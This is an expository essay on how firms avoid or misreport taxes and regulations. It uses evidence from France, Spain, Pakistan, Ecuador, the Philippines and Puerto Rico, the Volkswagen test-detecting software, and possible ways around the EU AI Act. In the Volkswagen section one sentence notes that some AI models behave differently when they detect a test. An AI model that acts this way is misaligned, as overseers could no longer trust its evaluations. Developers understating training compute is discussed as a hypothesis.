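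Outside records also limit relabeling, but only if they cover the fact a firm might misreport and someone uses them. Chinese invoices recorded how much a firm had bought and sold, and firms seem not to have manipulated their sales figures. The invoices were less informative about what an expense was for, and that was what firms relabeled. In Iran, VAT returns contained evidence of exaggerated growth, but income tax auditors mostly couldn't see them.

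The effect of firm size is harder to predict. Small firms may face less scrutiny. In many years the American tax authority audited fewer than 0.5 percent of companies with assets below $250,000. *How Do Firms Respond to Corporate Taxes?* reports an ETI of 0.99 for the smallest third of its companies and 0.86 for the largest third. But these estimates assume that all the companies pay the same interest rate. If small companies pay more to borrow, as they usually do, the estimates become 0.87 for the smallest third and 0.92 for the largest.

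In China, large firms responded more, at least in their reported R&D. About 80 percent of the small firms that could have moved up to the R&D minimum in 2011 didn't, compared with about half of the large ones. InnoCom also required firms to employ enough graduates and sell enough high-tech products, and small firms may have found these conditions harder to meet than the R&D minimum.

A firm also has to learn that a tax break exists before it can exploit it. Dashtimanesh and Vesal matched 2,562 pairs of Iranian parent companies and subsidiaries. When a subsidiary first applied for the full tax cut, its parent became as much as 88 percentage points more likely to apply. Some of this may be because affiliated firms grow at the same time. But when a subsidiary applied and also reported growth of almost exactly 50 percent, its parent became 26 percentage points more likely to report growth that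 close to 50 percent, and growing at the same time is unlikely to produce such a precise match.

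## Do size thresholds and inspections change what firms do or what they report?

Many rules apply only to firms above a certain size, so a firm can escape them by staying small or by reporting that it is small. In France, where a much-studied set of rules applies to firms with 50 or more employees, there is a spike in the number of firms reporting 49. Social security records suggest that many of these firms had grown past the threshold and underreported their size. Economists had long taken the spike as evidence that firms were refusing to grow.

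### The spike at 49 employees

In the years these studies cover, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to hold elections for a works council, a body of staff representatives with its own budget. It also had to set up a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. Far more firms declared 49 employees than 50 on their tax returns, and fewer firms than expected declared larger sizes.

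*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this pattern to estimate the cost of the rules. Firm sizes usually follow a power law, in which each doubling of size reduces the number of firms by the same proportion. The French tax data follow one such curve up to the spike and a lower one from about 59 employees. The paper models the rules as a tax that a firm pays on every worker once it has 50. Some firms stop at 49 to avoid the tax. Others pay it and hire fewer people than they otherwise would, which lowers the curve for larger firms.

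The drop in the curve gives the tax rate t:

1 + t = T^(−(1 − θ)/(β − 1))

Here T is the height of the upper curve as a share of its height without the rules, β is the slope of the power law, about 1.8, and θ describes how output grows with staff. Garicano and colleagues set θ at 0.8, so a firm with twice the staff produces about 74 percent more. The exponent is then −0.25, and their estimated tax of 2.3 percent corresponds to a T of about 0.91, which means there are about 9 percent fewer firms at each size above the threshold than the lower part of the curve would predict.

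Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost France 3.4 percent of GDP, mainly because wages can't fall enough to offset the added cost to firms, so some people lose their jobs. If wages could fall freely, the cost would be 1.3 percent. Almost all of that is compliance spending, and only 0.02 percent of GDP is output lost because firms are the wrong size. The compliance spending is a loss to society only if nobody else benefits from it, and Chetty raised the same issue about the cost of sheltering income. Garicano and colleagues argue that workers don't value the rules much, since wages don't fall above the threshold, but profit-sharing payments, at least, go directly to workers.

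The same spike can also support a much smaller estimate of the rules' cost. In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys (2012) modeled the rules as a one-time cost plus a payroll tax. They estimated the one-time cost at about a year's average salary and the tax at only 0.04 percent.

### Counting the employees again

These studies relied mainly on the number of employees each firm declared on its tax return. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) counts the employees again using social security records, which list every job separately.

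| Count | Where it comes from | Spike at 49? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared headcount | The employer's own figure, an average over the last day of each quarter | Yes |
| Rebuilt headcount | Social security records for the same four days | No |
| Rebuilt full-time equivalents | Hours worked during the year, from the same records | No |

Many of the errors must be innocent, because the declared and rebuilt headcounts often differ by a person or two even at firms far from the threshold. But the share of firms that declare too few employees rises from about 50 percent to 70 percent as the rebuilt count approaches 50. Declaring one employee too few also suddenly becomes more common at firms with 50 employees, declaring two too few at firms with 51, and so on, which in each case brings the declared count to 49. Smaller jumps continue among firms more than 20 employees above the threshold.

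Errors in the social security data do not seem to be blurring a real spike at 49 employees. If they were, some firms that truly had 49 employees would appear in the rebuilt data with 50 and others with 48. Firms with a rebuilt count of 48 would then be unusually likely to "over-report" by one, but they aren't.

### Why firms could declare the wrong number

The headcount on a tax return generally doesn't affect the tax bill, so tax inspectors had little reason to check it, and a false figure usually brought no fine. Labor inspectors concentrated on other problems, such as undeclared workers. Askenazy and colleagues read thousands of pages of the labor inspectorate's reports and found no sign that it checked firms' size.

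Lying to the social security system is harder than lying on a tax return. As Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, employers can be fined for each missing or false entry, and payroll software produces the declarations automatically. A firm with 53 workers could therefore report all of them to social security and still write 49 on its tax return.

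The works council and profit-sharing rules legally depended on full-time equivalents, not on the tax return. Calculating full-time equivalents requires each employee's hours, and until 2016 unions and staff couldn't see all the necessary records. The labor code gave full access only to an auditor appointed by the works council, so employees needed a works council to prove they were entitled to one. But anyone could look up the firm's declared size bracket online, because firms file their accounts with the commercial courts.

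A dispute over profit sharing for 2005 reached France's highest civil court in 2017. The works council's auditor counted 50.31, 50.00 and 50.14 employees in three crucial months, while the employer's auditor counted 49.98, 49.67 and 49.33. The court accepted the works council's figures.

Firms' behavior followed the declared count. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council in the following year jumps from about 25 percent to 60 percent when the declared count reaches 50. It does not jump when the rebuilt full-time-equivalent count reaches 50, even though that count is closer to the legal definition. Profit sharing follows the same pattern. This may be partly because firms with a works council already bear much of the cost and so have less reason to declare a false count.

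### What happens to the cost estimates?

Garicano and colleagues had considered false reporting and doubted that it mattered much, partly because investment per worker rises just below the threshold, as it would if firms were buying machines to avoid hiring. But underreporting headcount could produce the same rise. A firm with 52 workers that declares 49 appears to invest 6 percent more per worker than it does.

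Askenazy and colleagues found little sign that the threshold held firms back. In the rebuilt data, firms that declared 49 employees grew as much as firms that declared slightly more than 50, and value added per worker was about the same on both sides. Firms that declared 40 to 49 employees made more profit, about €6,400 per employee compared with €5,300 above the threshold. For a firm with 50 employees, the difference is about €55,000 a year, and the greater use of works councils and profit sharing above the threshold could explain about €40,000 of it. Workers receive around half of that €40,000 through profit sharing.

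Firms would have no reason to lie about their size if the rules cost them nothing. The rebuilt headcounts also change slightly less from year to year near the threshold, which suggests that the rules have a small effect on actual employment.

John Van Reenen, who co-wrote the 2016 study, replied with Aghion and Bergeaud in an appendix to *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, a later paper on French firms. They point out that up to 18 percent of the hours in the social security data are estimates, and that the data omit agency workers before 2018. Such errors could hide a real spike in full-time equivalents. However, the rebuilt headcount, which uses only the dates when each job began and ended, has no spike either.

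Their better argument is that the cost estimates don't depend on the exact position of the spike. The estimated tax comes largely from the shortage of firms well above 50 employees, and a firm with 200 employees is unlikely to have declared 49. The 2016 study also found a drop in the social security data, though it was less clear than in the tax data. In a 2022 extension of the model, firms can cheat at the risk of a fine, and the estimated tax stays the same. The extension assumes that the largest firms always get caught.

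False reporting therefore explains the spike well, but it doesn't rule out a real shortage of larger firms. Askenazy and colleagues plotted only firms with 30 to 70 employees, so their graphs don't show what happens above that range. Even if the shortage is real, the estimate of 3.4 percent of GDP assumes that every firm above the threshold bears the cost of the rules, yet more than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalents had sent the government no report of a works council election.

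Some independent evidence suggests a real effect. Aghion and colleagues found that the share of firms with patented innovations falls sharply just below 50 employees. If firms were only underreporting their headcounts, this would tend to hide such a dip, because the group below the threshold would then include somewhat larger firms, which usually innovate more. Underreporting could still explain the dip if the firms that do it are unusually unlikely to innovate.

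Since then, a 2019 law has made the social security headcount the reference for many of France's size rules, according to a technical note by Ucanss (2019), the employers' federation for the country's social security funds. In October 2024, Senator Stéphane Sautarel introduced a bill to raise the threshold from 50 to 100 employees.

### Spain and Pakistan

Two studies of tax thresholds used other figures in firms' accounts and tax returns to find out whether firms were really staying small.

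Spain has a special tax unit for companies with revenue above €6 million. They pay the same tax rates as smaller companies but face more audits and have to provide more information. In *Size-Dependent Policies and Firm Behavior*, Almunia Candela (2013), working with David Lopez-Rodriguez, studied companies' accounts from 1999 to 2011 and found that many reported revenue just below €6 million. During the boom years up to 2007, companies seem to have reduced their reported revenue by as much as 7.5 percent to stay below the threshold.

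The costs that companies reported help show whether they cut production or hid sales. Suppose a company could sell €6.2 million of goods and would spend half of that on materials. If it cuts production until its sales are €5.9 million, its spending on materials also falls and stays at about 50 percent of revenue. If it makes all the goods but hides €300,000 of sales, its spending on materials is 52.5 percent of the revenue it reports.

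Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that companies near the threshold mostly changed what they reported. The companies seem to have understated revenue and labor costs and overstated material costs. Reporting lower revenue and higher material costs reduces corporate tax and VAT, and reporting lower labor costs reduces payroll tax.

This check is weaker than the French one because the companies supplied both the revenue and cost figures. A company that buys finished parts instead of making them would also have high material costs and low labor costs, but it is hard to see why such companies would gather just below €6 million.

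Until 2016, manufacturers in Pakistan with yearly sales below 5 million rupees, roughly $50,000, generally didn't have to register for VAT. In *Size-Based Policies and Firm Growth*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2024) found that about 40 percent of firms just below this threshold were in the same narrow band of sales a year later, and more than 10 percent were there after five years. Owners near the threshold had no more firms than other owners did, so they weren't avoiding the tax by starting additional firms.

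In 2016 the government raised the threshold to 10 million rupees. Bashir and colleagues compared manufacturers that had been below the old threshold in every earlier year with other manufacturers. The smaller firms' revenue rose by 32 log points, or about 38 percent, relative to that of the others.

These firms might have been hiding sales before the reform and reporting them afterward. To test this, Bashir and colleagues looked at figures that other parties also report to the government:

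| Figure | Increase in log points | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 32 | 38 |
| Sales to customers who withhold tax | 35 | 42 |
| Wages | 12.2 | 13 |
| Imported inputs | 16.8 | 18 |

They conclude that the growth was real. The import figures are probably the best evidence, because goods have to pass through customs. The sales figures are less convincing, since a firm that used to avoid customers who report their purchases could have started selling to them openly without producing more. The wage figures are also weaker evidence, because the employer reports them and may have put existing workers on the books. Wages and imports also grew much less than revenue, perhaps because the firms became more productive or because part of the extra revenue came from more honest reporting.

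The study's choice of groups may also exaggerate the growth. A firm whose sales stayed below 5 million rupees every year until 2015 may have had some bad luck in those years, and its sales would then tend to recover even without a reform. Firms in the other group had exceeded the threshold at least once, in some cases because of an unusually good year, and their sales would tend to fall back. The groups' similar trends before 2016 don't rule this out, because the study used sales from all of those years to choose the groups. The import figures still make it likely that some firms grew in response to the reform, though perhaps by less than 38 percent.

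It makes sense that firms in the two countries responded differently. The Spanish threshold mainly raises the chance that inspectors will catch a firm cheating, which matters less to honest firms. The Pakistani threshold imposed a new tax and more paperwork on honest firms as well, so even they had a reason to stay small.

### Cleaner air on inspection days

In all of these cases, better records could in principle show whether a firm had changed its business. Inspections create a different problem, because a firm may really change what it does, but only while someone is measuring.

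Under the U.S. Clean Air Act, for example, many monitors for airborne particles operate only one day in six, on a schedule the government publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite measurements to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The difference was largest when pollution was high and an area was at greater risk of violating the federal standard.

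Ordinary weekly habits can't easily explain this, because a six-day schedule falls on a different day of the week each time. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped coordinate the reductions. The satellite data don't show which factories or drivers polluted less, or whether everyone involved knew the schedule.

This case doesn't fit well into either real responses or relabeling. Suppose a factory is monitored one day in six, and emits 80 units of pollution on that day and 100 on each of the other five. The monitor correctly records 80, and the air that day really is cleaner, but the reading understates the factory's average of almost 97. If the factory only moves its dirtiest work to the next day, this resembles a timing shift, although the factory moves the work itself and not a date in the accounts.

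It also affects which independent records can check a report. In France, researchers needed a headcount from another source. Here, a second monitor running on the same days as the first would not help, however accurate it was. The satellite was useful because it also measured the air on the other days.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen programmed this kind of behavior into diesel cars it sold. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software could recognize an official emissions test. The software used signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. During a laboratory test, a car drives on rollers in a fixed pattern and the steering wheel barely moves. When the software detected these conditions, it turned on the full emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the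 permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The laboratory's readings were accurate, because the cars were cleaner during the test. Volkswagen falsely claimed that the cars also met the standard in normal driving. A more careful laboratory test would have given the same result, so someone had to measure the cars in conditions that the software didn't recognize as a test. Researchers at West Virginia University did this by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, and they published the results in 2014.

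Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models.

The evidence of intent is stronger here than in the air pollution study, because engineers had to program the car to behave differently during a test. Regulators of AI may face a similar difficulty, since some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test.

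### Ways around the EU AI Act

AI companies also have reasons to look for legal ways to reduce their regulatory duties, by changing their products or how they describe them. The European Union's AI Act bases a company's duties on what its system is, what people use it for and who supplies it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

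Yew and colleagues call such behavior "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. They include only conduct that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose, and that makes economic sense for the company. They sort it by whether a company tries to fall outside the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption or enter a category with lighter duties.

| Aim | A possible move | What would change |
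|---|---|---|
| Fall outside the Act's scope | A person outside the EU makes the final decision, using an AI system's advice | The process gains a step, but the person may simply accept the advice |
| Qualify for an exemption | A company runs commercial work as a research project | Mainly the project's classification, at least until the results reach a product |
| Enter a lighter category | A company presents a system for schools as a general-purpose model with many uses | Mainly the description |

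The school example is close to pure relabeling, because students could use the same software in the same way. Adding a human decision-maker is a real change, and it would reduce the risk if that person checked the advice carefully. Yew and colleagues doubt that the person always would, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice. Moving a model's training to another country is also a real change, but it might make no difference to European users.

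These are hypotheses about what companies might do. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little such behavior had been documented under the AI Act when they wrote, so they rely partly on older cases from other fields. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

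The closest example from a technology company is a lawsuit that people in Illinois brought against Google under the state's biometric privacy law. Google argued that the law didn't apply because the photographs were processed on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. The drafters of the EU's AI Act anticipated a similar argument, and wrote in its introductory text that the Act should cover foreign companies that intend people in the EU to use their systems' output.

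It is still early to look for a pattern in how companies respond. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose models' market access and fine their providers only since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month.

The Act also has a numerical threshold somewhat like the French one. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Yew and colleagues mention other researchers' concern that companies could game such thresholds. A developer might train a smaller model, which would be a real response, or leave some of the operations out of its count. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company's bills provide a second measurement, but a developer with its own data centers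 may have the only detailed record.

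## Which responses are evidence of a robust underlying objective?

A firm has a robust objective if it keeps reaching the same end by different means when circumstances change or somebody blocks one of them. A single real response or relabeling is weak evidence of this, because a firm that only follows a habit can produce either. Observers learn more from what a firm does after its usual method stops working.

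### One end, several means

The idea comes from *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918), a textbook finished in 1890. James took the pursuit of an end by a choice of means as the mark of a mind, and he illustrated this by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go around it. If somebody builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to her. Romeo changes his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings reach the magnet only if their fixed path happens to lead there.

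James's most awkward example is a headless frog. If an experimenter puts acid on its right knee, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that the frog was acting for a purpose. They argued that a machine would not switch feet, just as pulling one trigger of a shotgun never fires the other barrel. James reported their reasoning without endorsing it, and he also compared such frogs' movements to a jumping-jack's. The spinal cord may contain a second reflex that takes over when the first fails, so a change of means can come from an existing backup.

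The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider studied how people recognize intentions in each other. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, explain that his basic distinction was between effects that people intend and effects that nobody intends. Heider thought people see an action as intentional when it adapts to reach a goal, a property he called equifinality.

People readily infer more than simple behavior shows. In *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, Pohl, Nikolovska and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos of robots that didn't look human. Viewers attributed more of a self to a robot that seemed to reach its goal by different means. But they did the same for a robot that merely moved efficiently or seemed to learn, and any one of these cues led them to credit the robot with most of the other qualities too. Somebody who sees a firm switch tax schemes once could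 likewise wrongly conclude that it would do anything to avoid tax.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way to predict something's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it, without first settling what goes on inside it. This approach suits firms, which have no single mind. It is reasonable to treat a company as wanting lower taxes if that predicts what it will do next better than a list of its habits does.

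*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, makes the test more exact. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. Even a very simple system can meet this definition, though a rock doesn't. The definition distinguishes systems that are trying to affect something from those that merely happen to affect it.

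The furniture maker's bookkeeper enters customer dinners as a sales conference, which lowers the firm's tax whether the bookkeeper is trying to save tax or simply always uses that heading. The returns would look identical in both cases. If the government then made entertainment deductible and conferences not, only a bookkeeper trying to save tax would change the heading.

A firm can pass this test for one change and fail it for another. It may find a new deduction when an inspector disallows the old one, but give up when the only remaining method could send the owner to prison. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree, and describing it requires specifying which obstacles would not stop the firm from pursuing its objective.

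### Does a costly response show more?

One view is that real responses are the best evidence because they cost something. Changing a heading in the books is nearly free, so even an owner who hardly thinks about tax might do it. Closing a workshop costs much more. Suppose the furniture maker turned down an order that would add $10,000 to its profit before tax, to avoid the $3,000 of tax on it. The owners would give up $7,000 after tax, and it would be hard to deny that they cared about the tax bill.

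Most real responses aren't sacrifices of this kind. The owners who canceled the machine expected to do better with their money elsewhere. In the two-margin model, removing the last dollar from taxable income costs a firm the same whether it invests less or pays an accountant. Canceling the machine matters more to the supplier and the workers than paying the accountant does, but at that margin it isn't a bigger sacrifice for the owners.

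A firm can also make a large real response without pursuing any objective. Imagine a furniture maker that spends all its after-tax cash on new tools and never compares the returns on different investments. With a profit of $200,000, it spends $160,000 on tools when the tax rate is 20 percent and $140,000 when the rate is 30 percent. Its investment falls by 12.5 percent, the same as the net-of-tax rate. An economist might easily attribute this response to careful calculation, when the owners are only spending the cash they have left.

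To tell this firm from one that compares returns, a researcher would need a reform that changed the returns on some investments more than on others. A firm that compares returns would then change its mix of investments, while this firm would have no reason to.

### Does relabeling show more?

The opposite view is that relabeling is better evidence, because the firm avoids the tax without changing what it does. A firm may cancel an order for a machine because sales are falling or a supplier went bankrupt, but it has far fewer reasons to move a cost from one heading to another. When firms in Texas relabeled expenses as cost of goods sold and kept using the same inputs, the tax advantage was the obvious explanation.

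That is convincing for firms as a group, but much less so for any single firm. A bookkeeper may pick a favorable heading because the software suggests it or because the last bookkeeper did. In the French headcounts, about 70 percent of firms close to the 50-employee threshold declared too few employees, but so did about 50 percent of firms further away, which had nothing to gain from it. If the threshold only added to the errors that firms would have made anyway, about five out of seven undercounts near it were unrelated to the rules.

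Relabeling also shows little about how hard a firm would work toward its objective, because it often takes little effort. An owner who saves $3,000 by changing a heading may not be willing to spend an afternoon looking for another $3,000.

### What happens when a means is blocked?

A better approach is to see what the firm does after somebody blocks the method. If an inspector disallows the deduction for the conference, an owner who wants to keep more money has a reason to look for another one, while a bookkeeper who was only repeating an old entry doesn't.

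Suppose, for illustration, that an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to be a profit seeker, which uses any device that raises its profit, or a habitual firm, which uses only one. A profit seeker relabels an expense in a given year with probability 0.8, and a habitual firm does so with probability 0.6. After seeing one relabeling, the observer should raise the probability that the firm is a profit seeker from 50 percent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent.

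The tax authority then closes the device. A profit seeker moves to a new one with probability 0.7, and the habitual firm with probability 0.1. If the firm moves, the odds that it is a profit seeker rise from 4:3 to 28:3, a probability of 90 percent.

| What the observer sees | Probability for a profit seeker | Probability for a firm with one habit | Chance that it is a profit seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
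| One relabeling | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Relabeling, then a new device after the old one closes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Relabeling, then no new device | 0.3 | 0.9 | 31% |
| Relabeling, then no new device when all the alternatives are expensive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 54% |

In the last three rows, the probabilities are for the second event only.

Ten years of the same relabeling would be much weaker evidence. A firm with a habit repeats it, so the observer learns very little after the first year. Someone who treated each year as independent evidence would wrongly reach 95 percent.

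The 90 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that a habitual firm rarely finds a new scheme. Such a firm might have an accountant who sends every client a new scheme whenever an old one closes. If that raises the firm's probability of adopting a new scheme from 0.1 to 0.4, the figure falls to 70 percent. The accountant, not the firm, would then be searching for new schemes, and the firm might stop avoiding tax if it changed accountants.

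The last row of the table illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to treat a firm's failure to switch as evidence that it isn't seeking profit. If the alternatives cost more than they save, a profit seeker usually won't switch either, so the failure is little evidence either way.

### Letters to firms in Ecuador

The closest real test is in *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017). In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority sent almost 8,000 notices to firms that had reported less revenue than their customers, banks and card companies had recorded. It asked them to correct their returns for 2008, 2009 and 2010. By then, the firms could no longer change what they had made or sold in those years, only what they had reported.

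Among firms that raised their reported revenue, those told the exact size of the gap raised the reported figure by 93 cents for each dollar of the gap. In the earliest round, the notices didn't include the amount, and firms raised their reported revenue by only 36 cents per dollar. Firms seem to have conceded roughly what they thought the authority could prove.

Firms that corrected their returns also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so their taxable profit hardly moved. They most often changed "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard for an inspector to check. If they had left their costs alone, they would have owed about $23 million more in tax, whereas the notices brought in about $2 million.

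Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that firms had honestly forgotten some of their sales and costs. Of the firms that raised their reported revenue, 38 percent had originally reported none. A firm that forgot part of its business should also have earned a similar profit margin on that part as on the part it reported, but the two margins were uncorrelated. And it is unlikely that so many firms would accidentally get their profit right while leaving out hundreds of thousands of dollars in both sales and costs.

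Some of the added costs may have been genuine. The tax authority chose firms for audit partly by their profit as a share of revenue, so a firm could make an audit less likely by reporting less of both revenue and costs. It would then have had real, unreported costs to add when the notice arrived. This possibility matters more for estimating how much the firms lied than for identifying their objective, because either way they offset most of the added revenue with added costs.

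This evidence is limited because only 10 to 20 percent of the firms filed a correction. The others may have had no interest in fighting over tax, or they may have found that ignoring the notice was the cheapest way to avoid the tax. The authority sent the notices by email, but it could legally prosecute a firm for not correcting a return only if it had delivered the notice by hand, so a firm could safely ignore the email and had no need to find a new way to avoid the tax.

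### Importers in the Philippines

In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) studied a case in which the Philippine government closed one method of avoiding import duties and left another open. The government required inspectors abroad to check shipments from nine countries before they left, but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers split up their goods or understated their value to stay below the limit. In 1990 the government cut the limit to $2,500 and then to $500.

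Imports from the nine countries then shifted toward special export zones, where goods entered duty-free. The shift amounted to 2.7 percent of all imports from those countries, and imports from elsewhere showed no similar shift. Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total duty avoidance was unchanged.

The shift was larger for products with higher tariffs. If the importers had wanted only to avoid the delay of an inspection, the tariff shouldn't have mattered.

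The tariff pattern also fits a model in which a new method has a setup cost. Suppose two importers each bring in $1 million of goods, one at a tariff of 20 percent and the other at 10 percent. Splitting shipments costs $200,000 times the square of the share of goods on which the importer avoids duty, and the new limit raises the $200,000 to $400,000. Using an export zone costs $160,000 times the square of that share, plus $20,000 to set up.

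| | 20% tariff | 10% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of goods avoiding duty before the reform | 50% | 25% |
| Net gain from splitting shipments after the reform | $25,000 | $6,250 |
| Net gain from using a zone | $42,500 | −$4,375 |
| What the importer does | Moves to a zone | Goes on splitting shipments |
| Share of goods avoiding duty after the reform | 62.5% | 12.5% |

In general, if splitting costs *a* times the square of the share, a zone costs *b* times the square, with *b* smaller than *a*, and the zone costs an extra *F* to set up, the importer moves when

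total duty at stake > 2√[*abF*/(*a* − *b*)]

With these numbers, the threshold after the reform is about $146,000. The first importer has $200,000 of duty at stake and ends up avoiding more of it than before. The second has $100,000 at stake and partly gives up. Both have the same objective, but an observer who looked only for a switch would find evidence of that objective only in the first.

The actual study compares groups of shipments by product and country, so it can't show that a particular importer changed methods. Some of the shift could have come from importers who already used the zones and expanded as their competitors shrank.

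Tax avoiders do not always find another way. In *Integrity for Hire*, another paper from the same year, Yang found that countries that introduced inspection programs of this kind went on to collect much more in import duties, while the growth of their other tax revenues hardly changed. Closing one exemption while leaving the zones open is much narrower than a whole inspection program.

*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* reports a field experiment that used mystery shoppers to find out which vendors were still selling a banned fish. Unannounced visits at random times reduced sales much more than visits on a predictable schedule. More frequent visits backfired because vendors learned faster how to get around them. A fixed backup would explain a single switch in behavior more easily than it explains vendors getting better at cheating as they gained experience with the inspectors.

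### When the Puerto Rico tax break ended

The American companies that lost their tax break in Puerto Rico faced a much larger obstacle. If they were determined to keep their tax bills low, we would expect them to have moved profit to other tax havens, but Garrett and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *How Elastic is the Demand for Tax Havens?*, found that they didn't expand their network of havens. The companies' market value also fell, which suggests that investors didn't expect them to replace the tax break.

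Puerto Rico was unusually hard to replace, so companies may not have failed the test even though they found no substitute. They could bring profits home from the island immediately and tax-free, whereas other havens only let them delay the American tax. They may also have already been using those havens as much as was profitable. Their failure to find a substitute belongs in the last row of the Bayesian table.

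The companies cut investment and American jobs, and they raised the share of their investment that went abroad by 12 percent relative to other firms. Suárez Serrato explains this with Slemrod's hierarchy, read as a sequence in which companies change production once they can no longer shift profits on paper.

These changes didn't bring the companies' tax bills back down to their old level, and their effective tax rates rose. By James's standard, a low tax bill wasn't their goal, because they didn't keep reaching it. Their behavior fits better with the pursuit of after-tax profit, since a plant in Ohio earned them less after tax once they could no longer book part of its profit in Puerto Rico. The move abroad supports this explanation, because a company that just spent whatever cash it had left would have invested less but would have had no particular reason to favor foreign plants.

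County employment figures, which are separate from the company data, also point to real job losses. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of county exposure to the tax break reduced employment growth by 7.2 percentage points, and the gap persisted 15 years after the repeal. But real effects are a poor guide to anyone's goals, because they include the reactions of businesses that the reform affected only indirectly. For each job the companies cut, about 3.87 others disappeared in the local area. A restaurant owner who may never have heard of the tax break might let a waiter go because the nearby drug plant has shrunk, and that lost job is part of the reform's effect.

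Marginal Revolution's *Is eliminating corporate tax havens such a good idea?* (2018) quotes an early abstract that reported a 38 percent fall in domestic investment and a loss of 1.0 million jobs. The paper's 2019 revision gives the smaller declines in total investment and American employment described earlier.

### When the reward changes direction

A change in what the government rewards can be as informative as a block. If a firm that habitually underreports its income starts overreporting it as soon as a higher figure lowers its tax, habit can't explain the switch. The clearest case is in Iran, where some firms exaggerated their income growth once growth earned them a lower tax rate.

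The Ecuadorian returns contain a weaker example. Among firms that owed tax, 5 percent of returns listed lower costs than suppliers and customs records showed. Leaving out costs raises taxable profit, so a habit of understating profit would produce the opposite. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that the firms were trying to make the whole business look small to avoid an audit, although some of these cases may be mistakes.

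A reversal is most convincing when the same firm has both understated and inflated its income. If some firms have always understated theirs and others have always inflated it, a new reward may only add the second group to the data.

### Which objective is it?

Even when a firm clearly switches methods, its goal could be the lowest possible tax bill, the highest after-tax profit, or a tax bill close to what the owner considers normal. Suppose the furniture maker faces a 30 percent tax rate and is used to paying about $60,000 in tax.

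| Situation | Lowest tax bill | Highest after-tax profit | A bill of about $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order would add $10,000 to profit | Turns it down | Accepts it | Accepts it and finds $10,000 of deductions |
| An adviser charges $5,000 for a scheme that saves $4,000 | Buys the scheme | Refuses | Refuses, unless the bill is too high |
| True profit falls by $30,000 in a bad year | Relabels as much as ever | Relabels as much as ever | Claims $30,000 less in doubtful deductions |

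A firm could avoid all tax on profit by earning none, but hardly any owner wants that. Lower tax is usually a means to something else, which is why the Puerto Rico companies could stop pursuing it and still pursue profit.

The Ecuadorian firms' response is harder to interpret. A firm with a target tax bill would report just enough extra costs to bring its taxable profit back to where it was, and on average the firms nearly did this. But a firm seeking the highest after-tax profit would do much the same if inventing costs was about as easy and safe as hiding revenue. A researcher could separate the two by looking at firms whose true profit had fallen, since only a firm with a target would then report more honestly.

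Heider distinguished between what a person is trying to do and why. An owner may be trying to lower the tax bill in order to have more money. If the next scheme costs more than it saves, the owner will drop it, and an observer looking only for tax avoidance will conclude that the owner had no lasting objective. But an owner who wants more money should take every tax saving that is worth more than it costs, so firms that leave such savings unclaimed are a problem for this interpretation too.

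## Do firms pursue lower taxes consistently?

Many firms do not pursue lower taxes consistently. American companies have left billions of dollars in tax refunds unclaimed, and many use fewer tax shelters than seem profitable. Some have paid tax on profits they had invented. A firm trying to keep as much money as it can might still do each of these things, but that explanation is more convincing for the unclaimed refunds than for the invented profits.

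### Unclaimed refunds

Until 2017, most American companies could use a loss either to reclaim tax from earlier years (a carryback) or to reduce tax on future profits (a carryforward). Suppose a company loses $100,000 and the tax rate is 35 percent. A carryback brings in $35,000 now. If the company waits two years to use a carryforward, the same saving is worth about $30,600 today at a 7 percent discount rate, and if it never makes a profit again, the carryforward is worth nothing.

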